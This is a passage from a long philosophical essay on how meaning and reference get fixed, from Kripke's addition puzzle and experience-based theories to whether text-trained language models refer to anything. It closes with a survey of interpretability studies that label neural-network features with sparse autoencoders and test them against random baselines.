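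The felt difference is also open to doubt. As with "Visiting relatives can be boring", people who deny that abstract thoughts have an experience of their own can attribute the difference to the words and pictures that come to mind, perhaps a whole animal in one case and something like a jigsaw in the other. Even some who give experience a central role in meaning share this doubt. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, sympathises with the doubters and instead examines how attention and grouping parts into wholes change what we see. This may explain how seeing a rabbit can be definitely about the whole rabbit, but addition isn't something we can see.

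A friend says, "Let's go to the bar later", and you picture the bar and ask what time. Pautz's test is to imagine the same moment with the same sounds, pictures, emotions and readiness to reply, but without the experience of thinking. Pautz can't imagine this, although it is easy to imagine life without hearing. Strawson suggested to him that without that experience he would just be very bored. Pautz replied that someone with all the same feelings wouldn't be bored. What one philosopher can imagine is not strong evidence, and introspection has already failed to settle whether there is an experience of thinking.

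For experience to settle that Nora means addition by "plus", meaning addition would have to feel different to her from meaning a function that matches addition except on numbers too long for her to think about.

### Could an experience contain a rule?

Graham, Horgan and Tienson would say that Kripke's comparison with a headache is a bad one, because a headache isn't about anything. Seeing a red cube presents a red cube, and they think that the experience of meaning addition is likewise about addition from the start. This answers the objection that a feeling is the wrong kind of thing to have content, but it doesn't explain how an experience that lasts a second can settle the right answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers, which was Kripke's main difficulty. He raised the same difficulty for the suggestion that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that nothing else explains. He called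 that suggestion desperate, and found it mysterious how a finite state could rule out an interpretation in terms of quaddition.

Some of Pautz's examples also count against the idea that the experience is sufficient. Suppose that a change in a baby's brain gives it, for a few seconds, the experience that supposedly makes adults think that two plus two equals four. The baby can't count and has no idea what numbers are, so it seems wrong to say it has thought about addition. In another example, a hunter called Elmer sees a rabbit, attends to the whole animal and insists that he is thinking about the rabbit and not about a part of it. Suppose that the experiences of thinking about rabbits and about undetached rabbit parts have been swapped in him, while everything else stays the same. If those experiences settle content, Elmer is now thinking about rabbit parts, which Pautz calls absurd.

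Charles Siewert argues that a case like the baby's is impossible, because experiences of thinking can occur only as part of a much larger whole. That fits Wittgenstein's point that understanding involves being able to go on. But if the experience can't occur without the abilities, we need a reason to think that the experience, rather than the abilities, settles the content. In a related objection, Bailey and Richards (2013) argue in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* that experience could determine content only if the two varied together in a certain way, and that Horgan, Tienson and Graham haven't shown that they do.

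### What the argument costs

Suppose that Nora definitely means addition, and that all the physical facts leave open whether she does. If experience settles it, experience can't be physical, because then the physical facts would have settled it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, phenomenal intentionality theory doesn't imply dualism by itself, but it does when combined with these two suppositions. Graham, Horgan and Tienson acknowledged that their position might amount to dualism.

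Pautz raises a dilemma for this appeal to experience. If the experience of meaning addition is just a brain process or a pattern of causes and effects, those who appeal to it have the same materials as everyone else and must still explain how these make the meaning addition rather than quaddition. Adding that the process feels like something doesn't help. If the experience is something more, basic laws must connect some brain states with the experience of meaning addition rather than quaddition, and other laws are needed for thoughts about rabbits, pictures and so on. Someone could avoid strict dualism by saying that these connections are necessary truths, but they would be just as unexplained. Pautz admits that his own view needs some unexplained connections between brains and sensory experience, though he hopes for only a handful.

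Convinced dualists can accept all this. Anyone else has more reason to reject one of the argument's first two steps than to accept its conclusion. Boghossian has defended another option, that facts about the contents of thoughts are basic. On this view, content can be definite without being settled by physical facts, and thoughts need not feel like anything.

### Some meanings are more natural than others

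Lewis thought that the physical facts can settle the matter if we take account of how natural the candidates are. A *natural* property makes the things that have it really alike. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which means being green until a certain date and blue after it. If that date is in the future, all the emeralds anyone has seen so far fit both descriptions, but it would be perverse to conclude that emeralds are grue. In 1983 Lewis applied the idea to Kripke's puzzle. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does something different. Nothing about Nora indicates that she intends to treat big numbers differently, so on Lewis's view she means addition.

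Naturalness further constrains the best interpretation of a person. If several contents fit someone's behaviour and circumstances equally well, the person has the most natural one. Lewis wrote that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, since its definition has an extra "otherwise". But quaddition isn't hopelessly unnatural, and a person could still mean it. Someone who had learned Kripke's definition and watched out for numbers of 57 or more would have something in them that marked the exception. The constraint also favours interpreting someone as meaning rabbits rather than attached rabbit parts, if being a rabbit is more natural.

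Boghossian objects that the idea of a natural property comes from thinking about similarity and the laws of nature, and he sees no obvious way to extend it to mathematical functions. James Shaw's 2023 version avoids this objection by using only the everyday idea of regularity. Shaw says Nora means addition because addition is the most regular way to continue from the answers she clearly got right.

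Critics also say that we know what we mean without working out which candidate is most natural. This is less of a problem than it looks, because we can know that something is true without knowing what makes it true. People knew when they were drinking water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. But Lewis's theory doesn't explain the special authority people have about what they themselves mean.

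Pautz accepts naturalness but thinks Lewis left out experience at an earlier stage. Suppose Karl reaches for something round in front of him. The principle of charity rules out interpreting him as wanting a saucer of mud and believing that one is there, because that belief wouldn't fit his evidence. Pautz holds that Karl's evidence depends on what he sees and feels. If a creature had never experienced anything, nothing would rule out the mud interpretation, and its beliefs would be massively indefinite. Pautz therefore makes experience the source of definite content, but he means ordinary sensory experience, not a special experience of thinking. He admits that his theory is incomplete until someone says exactly what makes an interpretation the best one.

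For a robot, it matters whether evidence requires experience. Lewis suggested that a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. Pautz replies that this has the same problems as other causal theories, and that many brain states respond to the surroundings without being experiences. But such a state might still be evidence. If a camera signal can count as evidence that something round is there, Lewis's constraints could rule out the saucer of mud even for a robot that felt nothing.

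### Content that is never fully definite

Quine and Dennett agree with Graham, Horgan and Tienson that the physical facts do not fully determine content, but they conclude that content is partly indeterminate. On their view, no further fact determines whether the people the linguist is studying mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Dennett likewise saw no fact about whether the tribe's "glug" meant methane or any hydrocarbon gas.

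This is much less drastic than the conclusion of Kripke's sceptic. It is certain that the people's word doesn't mean "spoon" and that Nora's "plus" doesn't mean multiplication. The choice between the remaining meanings makes no difference to anything anybody will ever do. The function that matches addition until the numbers are too long for Nora would never lead her to a different answer, and a hunter who wants an undetached rabbit part will aim at the same animal as one who wants a rabbit.

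The view is harder to accept about ourselves. When we think about addition, we seem to be thinking about a function that carries on in the same way forever, not whichever function matches it as far as we can count. But the people in Pautz's imaginary community would say the same. Quine and Dennett therefore need to explain this impression of definiteness, but it doesn't refute them.

If they are right, no fact determines whether the calculator's "+" means addition or a function that differs from it beyond eight digits. The same would be true of Nora's "plus", although her limit is higher, so machines would be no worse off than people in this respect. Lewis's constraint, if it works, favours addition for both.

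If experience settles content, however, Nora has something that an unfeeling calculator lacks and that no interpreter can give it by adding a label. An engineer who writes "addition" beside the calculator's plus key may have a definite thought about addition, but that thought is the engineer's, and the calculator would work exactly the same if the label were "quaddition".

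## Whether a language model trained on text refers to anything

People can already read the words that a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) produces, so nobody needs to label them. Suppose one produces "Uranium is denser than lead". The sentence is true, and someone who didn't know this could learn it by reading it. But a model that learned only from text has never had contact with uranium, so the word "uranium" may refer to a metal only for the people who read it.

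A language model starts by replacing each word, or part of a word, with a *vector*, a long list of numbers that can represent a position in a space. At first the positions are random. During training, the model receives the beginning of a passage, such as "The reactor runs on enriched", and gives every possible next word a probability. It then gets a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the word that actually came next. If that word is "uranium", a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.6 gives about 0.5. The training procedure changes the model's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. "Uranium" and "plutonium" appear in similar passages, so their vectors end up close together and far from the one for "coconut". The model also adjusts each vector to the surrounding text, so "bat" has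 different positions in a story about caves and a report of a cricket match.

Harnad denies that replacing symbols with vectors helps. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he writes that numbers are symbols too, with arbitrary shapes, and might as well be strings of 0s and 1s. The vectors' positions are less arbitrary, because they reflect how people use the words. But the learner who had only a Chinese dictionary could also work out how each word was related to the others without knowing what any of them meant.

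### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells it, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself.

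Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would sometimes fail. For example, it could not usefully tell a castaway how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across the objects involved. Language models now routinely answer questions like this. An octopus that had heard only two people's messages might still fail, since the models learned from far more text, a large part of the internet. But the prediction was meant to show a limit on what a system can do after learning from text alone, and it was wrong about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch.

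The story's claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction. Suppose one castaway asks whether a rock she has found could contain uranium, and the octopus replies, "Is it heavy for its size?" The reply is useful, but the octopus has never connected a rock with the signal for "rock", and it doesn't know that the signals are messages. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what someone intends to communicate with them, so by that definition the octopus means nothing, however well it performs.

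As in the Chinese room, the answers are fluent by stipulation, so their fluency can't show that the octopus means anything. But unlike Searle, who followed rules he was given, the octopus found its patterns in what people said about their surroundings. If the islands had been different, the messages and the patterns in them would have been different too.

### Five things people call grounding

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière think this dependence on the world is the beginning of an answer. They posted their paper in April 2023, and the final version appeared in February 2026. Their "vector grounding problem" is whether a model's vectors and outputs can be about things outside language without depending on anyone's interpretation, and they argue that this is possible.

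They begin by separating five relations that researchers call "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | An example with "uranium" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word and the metal |
| Sensorimotor | A word and inner states used in perceiving and acting | The word and a stored image of grey metal |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Uranium", "metal" and "radioactive" |
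| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Two engineers checking that they both mean enriched uranium |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | The word and an entry in a database of elements |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The database entry consists of more symbols, and the stored image can connect the word to the metal only if the image is already connected to the metal. The engineers can check that they agree only if their words and thoughts already have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit. A model could learn those inferences from text. Inferences aren't enough for "uranium", because someone could know every inference people draw with the word and still not know which metal it refers to.

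They count Harnad's 1990 proposal as merely sensorimotor because it connects words with inner copies of sensory input, but this understates the proposal. Harnad's copies came from real horses through sensors, and his robot had to find horses and interact with them. In 2023 Harnad agreed that the symbol grounding problem is all about reference, so the dispute is over what it takes to connect a word with its referent.

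### Selected for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their answer from teleosemantics, which explains content by function. On their account, a state inside a model refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. A process of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The model must also use the information, for instance in producing its answers.

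The first condition is easy to meet. Chemists weighed uranium and recorded the results, other people wrote textbooks, and the model learned from their text. If uranium had been lighter than lead, the textbook writers would have written that, and the model would probably have produced a different sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium either and know about it only from what others have said or written, but nobody doubts that they can think about it. A model is one more link in this chain, although all of its connections to the world are indirect, while people have many direct ones.

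The second condition is harder because predicting the next word isn't the same as being right about the world. When a model in training reaches a pamphlet that says uranium floats on water, the correct prediction is the false word "floats". So Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They describe a simple version in which accuracy is the only aim, and with uranium it would go like this:

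1. The model gives two answers to a question about uranium's density. One says that uranium is denser than lead, and the other says that lead is denser.
2. Human judges pick the more accurate answer.
3. The training procedure makes the chosen answer more probable and the other one less probable.
4. After many such questions, the inner states that remain are those that help the model to give accurate answers.

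On this account, those states have the function of carrying information about uranium, so they can misrepresent it. A model can have states about uranium even if it sometimes makes things up.

Step 2 is the weak point, because the judges don't check the answers against uranium itself. They compare them with what they already believe or can look up. If they all share a mistaken belief, the training will reward the mistake. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second program on the judges' choices to predict what people will prefer, then train the model to score well with that program. So perhaps the model's states have the function of tracking what judges will approve of. Asking the judges for accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because a function that designers merely assign to a state gives it only derived meaning.

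Deciding whether the model's state represents uranium or the judges' beliefs about uranium is like deciding whether the frog's state represents a fly or a small, dark, moving thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière see theories of content as scientific explanations, and think that philosophical worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided. But the choice matters here, because if the state represents the judges' beliefs, the model isn't referring to uranium.

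*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) raises a related objection. A frog goes hungry if its detector misfires, whereas a model's mistakes matter only because people mark them down, so its selection history is connected to the world only through those people. This difference is real, but an indirect connection doesn't necessarily rule out reference. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs because a trainer rewards it, and its inner signal is still about kerbs. The trainer can see the kerbs, however, and people who judge a model's answers can check only some of them directly, such as how many words a sentence has. The case for reference is weaker for uranium, because most judges depend on books for what they know about it.

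The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, should determine whether a model's states are about anything, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate matter, because simple animals have states that are about things and a complex machine might lack them. They also accept that if a model's numbers matched those of a fine-tuned model by pure chance, it would refer to nothing, even though it would respond to every question in the same way. Teleosemantics gives the same verdict on Swampman, but the verdict is easier to accept for a model because few people start out certain that a model has thoughts.

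More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. People can write that uranium is dense in countless ways, and a model that tracks this one fact can predict all those sentences more efficiently than one that memorises them. They expect this mainly in narrow domains with strict rules, and their best evidence comes from models trained on the moves of a board game. It would be much harder to show for uranium, which people discuss in settings as varied as chemistry lessons, spy novels and arguments about energy.

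### Cameras and bodies

If a model trained only on text can refer to things, cameras and bodies aren't necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they aren't sufficient either. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of representing anything beyond the pictures and captions. Another is SayCan, in which a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to the robot didn't change what it refers to.

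In remarks published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the interesting cases have changed. In newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, a single model learns from images, language and records of a robot's own position and movements. Training keeps at least some of the model's inner states because they help the robot achieve a certain result. For example, a robot of this kind could be trained to sort ore with a radiation detector, with its training depending on whether the rocks it picks really contain uranium. Judges' beliefs about uranium would then make no difference, so the case that this robot has states about uranium would be much stronger than the case that a chatbot does.

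Harnad could accept much of this. He wrote in 2023 that a language model inside an independent robot "would have a shot at it", if the robot could learn to recognise and handle enough of the things its words refer to. He still disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whether the chatbot's words refer to anything.

None of this implies that models are conscious. Some neurons in a mammal's visual cortex respond to edges and may represent them, but nobody thinks that a neuron understands or experiences anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise claim that a language model's states may represent things, but they deny that having content is enough for a mind, knowledge or understanding.

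### Borrowed grounding

Harnad agrees that most people learn about uranium from other people's words, but he thinks the comparison with a language model leaves out their prior experience of the world. Someone who reads that uranium is a heavy, silvery metal found in certain rocks can already recognise metal, rocks and heavy things. "Uranium" then gets its connection to the world through those words, as "zebra" did. Harnad calls this indirect grounding. It requires some words to be grounded directly, and a text-only model has none. From his work on dictionaries, he now estimates that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough for a whole language.

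In 2023 an anonymous correspondent suggested to Harnad that language models are like blind people, who learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. He replied that blind people understand those descriptions because they have grounded many other words in their own experience of touch, sound and movement. A model has no such experience. Its words are grounded for the people who wrote its training text and those who read its answers, but not for the model itself.

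The Chinese dictionary helps to show which parts of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument this one answers. The people who compiled the dictionary had experienced Mondays, so their entry for Monday carries information about Mondays. A learner who memorises the entry therefore has an indirect causal connection to Mondays too, but doesn't know what the word means. This is strong evidence that such a connection isn't enough for understanding, but weaker evidence that it isn't enough for reference. If the learner copied out a sentence containing the word, we would naturally say that the word still referred to Monday, even though the learner didn't know that.

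Harnad is interested in what words mean *to* the system that uses them, and he wrote in 2023 that he didn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" was. In *Language writ large* (2025), he says that GPT-4 can do an astounding amount with words but lacks the feeling of meaning or understanding them. Even a perfect account of how a model's states refer to uranium would leave out that feeling.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach a similar verdict by comparing two routes to an answer. In one, a person with a question consults what other people have written and interprets it. In the other, the person types the question into a model and interprets what comes out. Let *h* be the person's situation, P_human(*h*) the set of propositions that a well-informed person could get from reliable writing, and P_AI(*h*) the set that the person gets from the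 model's output. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that everything the person takes from the output could also have come from the reliable writing. If the output includes the statement that uranium floats, the condition fails, and Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination. The standard is what reliable writing supports and not truth itself, so a mistake that all the reference books share would pass.

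A person can also learn about the world through direct experience, for example by picking up a lump of lead and feeling how heavy it is. A language model cannot, so Floridi and colleagues conclude that it gets round the symbol grounding problem without solving it, by using text whose words people have already connected with things. In their view, it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France.

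Their comparison helps describe when a model is reliable, but it can't settle whether the model refers to anything. It starts from the assumption that a person does the interpreting, and the condition for soundness would be the same if the model's inner states did refer to uranium.

Floridi and colleagues extend their conclusion to models with cameras, because photographs are human-made, and to robots, because robots process sensor data and don't experience their surroundings. The second reason is hard to apply consistently, since human eyes also turn light into signals, and the brain has only those signals to work with. The remaining difference is that people have experiences, so the argument about robots depends on whether meaning requires experience. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently rich connection between sensing and acting could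 someday amount to genuine grounding.

Replying in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad accepts their conclusion about language models but wants a stronger word than "circumvent". He says that models are cheating on the Turing test with an enormous set of crib notes, a possibility that Turing didn't explicitly consider. He also thinks that an arrow for experience is a poor substitute for the ability to do things with what words refer to. But he allows that a model can give a person a new grounded word. If someone already knows "heavy", "metal" and "rock", a chatbot's description of uranium will serve as well as a teacher's, because only the learner's words need to be grounded. So learning from a model doesn't show that the model means anything.

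### Does anyone have to mean it?

The most sweeping conclusion comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever uses them has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

Their support for the first premise begins with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes an object in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that this is what she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most of us will judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, against the most natural interpretation. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre five-year-old if the speaker is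 comparing him with other children his age, and false if the comparison is with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that when a model produces such a sentence without a prompt that settles the comparison, there is no fact about what it has said.

"Uranium" is a harder case for them, since it has only one ordinary meaning in English. They answer that a string of letters has no meaning in itself and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can mean part of a car in British English, and a speaker's intention determines which of the two they are using. They think the same is true of every word.

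A common reply is that words keep their public meaning whoever produces them. People who never met Aristotle can refer to him because they use the name as others do. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have suggested that a language model could refer in the same way, by relying on the linguistic community, and so have Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. This doesn't apply to every mark shaped like a word. If ants happened to trace the word "uranium" in the sand, their trail wouldn't refer to uranium, because its shape would have nothing to do with the metal. A model, however, produces the word where it does because English speakers have used it for uranium.

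A station announcement is a simpler case. A computer assembles "The train at platform 4 is for Leeds" from recordings and a timetable, without anyone intending to say it. If the train is going to York, the announcement is meaningful but false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the railway company intends its announcements to count as English, but the company behind a chatbot has the same intention for the chatbot's sentences. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, and the customer could hardly have relied on a meaningless string. If a company's general intention is enough, the chatbot's sentences have a literal meaning, though the chatbot didn't give it to them.

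Public meaning leaves some things open, such as which kind of bat a sentence is about. The surrounding text usually settles this. Something inside the model may also settle it, because the model's vector for "bat" differs between a story about caves and a report of a cricket match, and the difference affects what it produces next. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that if a model's inner states have content, its users can misinterpret its output, much as Sita's listeners misinterpreted her. A state that settles which kind of bat the model goes on to describe does part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye thought required an intention, though it isn't necessarily an intention itself.

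One of their reasons for the second premise is the vector grounding problem itself. They say that models trained on text have no information about the things words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about the first of their conditions, that reason fails. The premise could still be true, since a neuron that represents an edge doesn't intend anything. An interpretationist would look at the whole system and ask whether the best explanation of what it does includes an intention to tell the user about uranium. Such an intention is more plausible in a model that looks up the density and corrects a mistake in its draft than in one that only completes a sentence.

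### Four kinds of meaning

Part of the disagreement arises because the participants are asking about different things when they ask whether "Uranium is denser than lead" means anything:

| Kind of meaning | What someone is asking about the model's sentence | Who denies or affirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Content of an inner state | Is some state inside the model about uranium? | Coelho Mollo and Millière affirm it for some models |
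| Public meaning | Do the words say, in English, that uranium is denser than lead? | Defenders of public meaning affirm it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny it |
| Speaker meaning | Does the model intend to tell anyone this? | Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny it |
| Understanding | Does the model grasp what the sentence says? | Harnad and Floridi and colleagues deny it |

Public meaning, internal content and intention do not always occur together, even in ordinary cases. A computer-generated station announcement has public meaning although the computer intends nothing, and a neuron's response to an edge may have content although it belongs to no language. Someone can therefore consistently hold that a chatbot has states about uranium, that its sentence is true in English, and that it neither intends nor understands anything.

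Coelho Mollo and Millière still disagree with Harnad's view that other people's words can't connect a model's words with things unless the model has grounded some words directly. On reference alone, they have the stronger case, because people's words often refer to things that only others can identify, as Putnam's "elm" did. Their claim that fine-tuning gives an internal state the function of tracking uranium, and not just the judges' opinion of it, is much less secure.

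A model's inner states may not divide up the world as English does, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because models have such an unusual training history, the contents of their states may be partly or wholly alien. For example, the state that helps produce the word "uranium" might track a mixture of metals, reactors and danger that was useful for predicting text but has no English word. If the model wrote "uranium is denser than lead", the sentence would still have its usual English meaning, but the state that helped produce it would be about that mixture.

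## What labels on a neural network's inner states show

A language model might have a state that tracks some mixture of metals, reactors and danger. This state would be a pattern of activity that comes and goes as the model processes text. Training leaves only numbers, so searching the program for the word "uranium" wouldn't find it. Interpretability researchers look for such patterns and label them. A good label lets them predict something about the network, but even an untrained network can have states with good labels.

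### How a state gets its label

Many researchers have thought that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more things than it has units. On this hypothesis, each thing has its own direction in the space of possible activity, and only a few are active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network trained to recover these directions.

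Let x be the list of numbers that records the activity in one layer as the model processes one word. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and the matching z is how active that feature is. For a passage about fog on the Golden Gate Bridge, the sum might be five times one direction plus twice another, with millions of other features at zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the rebuilt x as close as possible to the original, without using any labels for fog or bridges.

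In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Chalmers describes it, their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at any one time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and also to some other bridges. When the team amplified this feature, Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the features seemed to have an interpretation, but Claude itself produced the interpretations.

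Nobody can read through 34 million features, so a language model usually writes the labels. It receives the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "the color black". A language model then tests the description by using it to make predictions. In one common test, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activated the feature. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

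A high score therefore means the label predicts when the feature is active. The score doesn't measure what, if anything, the feature does in the network.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether high scores depend on the network having learned something. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and compared five versions of each model:

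- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with all its numbers replaced by random ones of similar size
- the same, but with the trained vectors for words left in place
- a control, in which the model keeps its training but receives fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice

They trained separate autoencoders on different layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A version of Llama 3.1, another language model, wrote and tested the labels.

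The randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively badly, but the gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. One feature in the trained model, labelled as relating to the colour black, scored 0.993. Two features from the control scored 0.503 and 0.497.

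The untrained networks had features that look quite sensible. One was active on the word "papers", in passages about abrasive papers, student essays and the documents a driver should carry. In a network with trained word vectors but otherwise random numbers, another was active on "small", and its label mentioned adjectives of size.

A random network can have a feature for "papers" because the word enters the network as the same vector every time. Suppose that vector is a sum of a few directions, which we can write as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z has few entries that aren't zero. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix W of random numbers, the result is

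Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may strengthen this kind of structure. They left open which explanation matters more. The control removes the regularity at the start by giving "papers" a different vector each time it appears.

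One measure did separate trained from random networks. Let p(w) be the share of a feature's activity that falls on the word w. The entropy of the feature,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

is zero if the feature responds only to "papers" and log 8 if it responds equally to eight words. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the randomised models it tended to be lower, and it did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still had labels that predicted them well. One scored 0.957 with a label about numbers used as identifiers, and its top passages included street addresses in Austria, Switzerland and Italy.

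The labels can also miss what a feature's sample passages have in common. For one feature in a late layer of the trained model, all five sample passages were about the company Procter & Gamble, but the label described short fragments of words and still scored 0.713.

The result from Heap and colleagues shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a network has learned the concepts in the labels. They stress that this does not mean sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and they mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

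The untrained network's "papers" feature carries information, since its activity depends on whether the word is in the text. It therefore meets the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for being about something, at least if that thing is a word. It fails the second, because no training has selected it for any function. An interpretationist would also deny that it has content, since an untrained model's output is nonsense and attributing beliefs about papers to the model wouldn't help explain it. So a label can be accurate even when the state it describes has no content on either account.

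### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They began with artificial data so that they would know which directions an autoencoder should find. They chose 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example from about 20 of them. When every direction was equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered nearly all of them. The other three types accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered reasonably good, but they recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found three out of 3,200.

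They then made some directions much more common than others, as in real networks. Each of the four types now accounted for 71% of the variation. The best type found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

For a real network, Gemma 2 2B, nobody knows the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose directions had to stay fixed at random values, or close to them, and with ones in which random numbers decided what each feature would respond to. These are the main scores they report:

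| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well it rebuilds the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well one feature picks out a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly changing features edits a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might replace the features active for "Paris" with those active for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak there.

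The table makes the random versions look better than they were, and full training clearly helped. The closest matches generally came from the version whose directions only had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points, which left a good deal of room for learning. With directions fixed completely at random, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and an autoencoder of this kind scored 0.58 for rebuilding the activity.

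The single-feature test is the weakest evidence for meaningful features, because a completely random set of directions could do as well on it as a trained one. In one comparison, both scored 0.70. The autoencoders for Gemma had 73,728 features, and anyone who searches that many for the best match to "positive review" will probably find a fairly good one by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described the method as valuable.

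### Swapping activity between two sentences

Some researchers go beyond labeling states and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and that they have found where it stores each intermediate result. To test this, they change a supposed intermediate result and check whether the output changes as it should if the network is using that algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One simple algorithm for the task works out a single fact, whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then picks the other person. A test of whether a network works this way might go as follows:

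1. Run the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, in which the second person gives, and record the activity in one layer.
2. Do the same with "Tom and Ana found a key. Tom gave it to", in which the first person gives.
3. Use an *alignment map* to rewrite each record as a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers are supposed to hold the fact about who gives.
4. Copy those numbers from the second list into the first, and run the map backwards to turn the result into ordinary activity.
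5. Let the network continue from there. The algorithm now has "first person gives" together with Juana and Kristi, so the answer should be "Kristi".

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This is a much stricter test than labelling because the inner state has to affect the network's output.

But the result depends on the alignment map. If the map leaves the activations unchanged, the information about who gives has to be in particular units. With a linear map, it can also be in a direction that spans many units. A nonlinear map can reshape the space of activations in almost any way, as long as the change is reversible.

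Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map will do, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the steps of the algorithm, in the right order.
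5. The network solves the task.

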